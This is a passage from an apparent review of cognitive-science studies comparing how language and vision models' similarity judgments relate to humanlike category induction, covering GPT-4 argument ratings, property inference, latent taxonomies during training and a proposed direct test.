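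A second experiment tested whether GPT-4 used its own similarity judgments when rating arguments. Han and colleagues had 610 people rate the strength of 1,168 arguments from 0 to 100 and gave the models the same arguments. They separately asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the animals and vehicles were. Those similarity ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.6 in all three domains (mammals, birds and vehicles). But GPT-4's ratings of arguments from one animal to all mammals had no correlation with people's. The researchers also put GPT-4's similarity ratings into the similarity-coverage formula. The formula's argument ratings matched people's better than GPT-4's own did for mammals and birds, but not for vehicles.

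GPT-4 thus gave fairly humanlike similarity judgments but still generalized unlike people. Han and colleagues suspect that training with human feedback had made it less likely to generalize from one animal to a whole class. On arguments about a single kind of thing, it did nearly as well as the formula applied to people's similarity ratings. Those results slightly overstate how well GPT-4 matches people, because the researchers reported the prompt that matched people best.

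### Taxonomy or similarity?

If a language model concludes that robins have a property because birds do, it might rely on the fact that robins are birds, or only on the similarity between "robin" and "bird". In 1998, the psychologist Steven Sloman found that people extend a property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds. If people relied only on category membership, they would find the two inferences equally good.

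Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They told each model that a category, such as birds, was "daxable", an invented property, and asked whether some other thing was daxable. Half of these things belonged to the category, and both halves included things more and less similar to it. For example, a bee is very similar to a bird in the human THINGS embedding but is not a bird.

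The models judged category membership correctly in 79 to 90% of cases. Their tendency to answer "yes" also correlated with similarity, at 0.59 to 0.68 when the similarities came from people's odd-one-out choices and at 0.26 to 0.42 when they came from the senses of words in text. Some of the correlation with the human-based similarities would appear even if a model used only membership, because the researchers represented each category by the average position of its members, which tends to place members close to their category.

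Rodriguez and colleagues also looked for the part of the models' activations that determines whether they judge one thing to be a kind of another. Copying that part from a prompt about birds and robins into a prompt about birds and orchids should change the answer from "no" to "yes". The best copying method gave the expected answer in 80 to 85% of a balanced set of cases, but in only 63 to 67% of cases where membership and similarity predicted different answers. The models' activations apparently don't keep membership and similarity separate.

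This resembles Sloman's finding, but the study included no new human data. Sloman didn't test whether people extend a property from birds to similar things that aren't birds, such as bats. So we don't know whether people make the mistakes about bees that a similarity-based model would make.

### How induction develops during training

A model's training text may describe which properties robins share with other birds, so it is hard to tell whether the model is generalizing or recalling that text. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing eight things with made-up names and properties and arranging them in a hidden tree. Things on the same branch shared properties, as robins and sparrows do. The researchers added sentences about the invented things to the ordinary training text of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. These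 sentences made up about 2 to 4% of the tokens.

One further property appeared in the text for only one of the eight things. For that thing's closest relative, the trained models gave this property a higher probability than properties of more distant things. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties. Activations also became more similar for things that shared a lower branch, and grouping the things by their activations in the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 recovered the whole tree. Shared properties thus produced both the similarities and the pattern of generalization, as Tversky's account of similarity and the similarity-coverage model together would suggest.

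With the same amount of added text, larger models generalized less. They also memorized the individual facts faster, and the researchers think this reduced the pressure to group things together. Additional ordinary training before the new text was added strengthened the generalization. The study used a tree of eight things with no exceptions, which is far simpler than real categories, and its main experiments didn't compare the models with people. It therefore shows that learning to predict text can produce the kind of induction people use, but not that this induction is as strong as people's.

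### One setting, several kinds of likeness

Comparing existing models can't show whether similarity agreement and humanlike generalization rise and fall together for a common reason. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied one training setting, α, and kept the architecture the same. At α = 0 the network learned only to name a picture's category, and at α = 1 it learned only which pictures are likely to occur, which requires attention to the whole image. They trained networks at 11 settings of α and tested them on six measures. The table shows the setting at which agreement with people was highest on each measure.

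| Measure | Best setting of α |
|---|---|
| Relying on the parts of a picture that people use | about 0.3 |
| Judging how glossy a surface is | 0.5 |
| Judging which distorted image patch is closer to the original | 0.6 |
| Making errors on the same altered pictures as people | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Using shape rather than texture to name objects | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Reproducing how people's answers vary on ambiguous pictures | 0.8 |

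Every measure was best at an intermediate setting. Similarity judgments, shared errors and the use of shape peaked at similar settings, as we would expect if some common property of the networks supported all three. The peak for shape is uncertain because the paper also describes reliance on shape as rising steadily with α. The other measures peaked further apart, so no single setting made a network most humanlike on every measure.

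In the similarity test, people judge which of two distorted patches looks more like an undistorted one, so the test measures how they perceive blur and noise, not how they relate concepts such as dog and cat. The study trained its networks for the similarity, error and shape tests on ImageNet, but trained those for the gloss and ambiguous-picture tests on other image sets. The result therefore suggests that one training choice can make networks more like people in several ways at once, but it provides little evidence about concepts.

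### The missing direct test

Researchers often treat it as settled that models closer to human similarity judgments also generalize more like people. For example, in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford and colleagues list more humanlike errors as a benefit of higher alignment, but they cite earlier work for this and don't test it. *More Accurate, Less Human* tested shared errors and THINGS choices in the same models, and found that the models' rankings on its different tests agreed only weakly to moderately. Agreement on similarity seems to predict humanlike learning moderately well when the learning task uses the same distinctions as the similarity judgments, and weakly otherwise. That estimate rests mostly on two tasks with three hidden rules.

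A direct test would measure each model's agreement with human similarity judgments on one set of objects and its generalization on another. The rules and properties to be learned would not be derived from similarity judgments. People and models would see the same examples in the same order, and the score would count shared mistakes after allowing for accuracy, as error consistency does. Testing each model before and after tuning on human similarity judgments would help separate the effect of similarity from other differences between models. None of these studies did all of this, though Demircan and colleagues' 2023 comparison of tuned and untuned networks came closest.

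The test would also need a ceiling, measured by how well one group of people's similarity judgments predict how another group generalizes. If those judgments predicted only a third of the variation in how others extend a new property, a model that matched them perfectly could not be expected to do much better on that basis alone.
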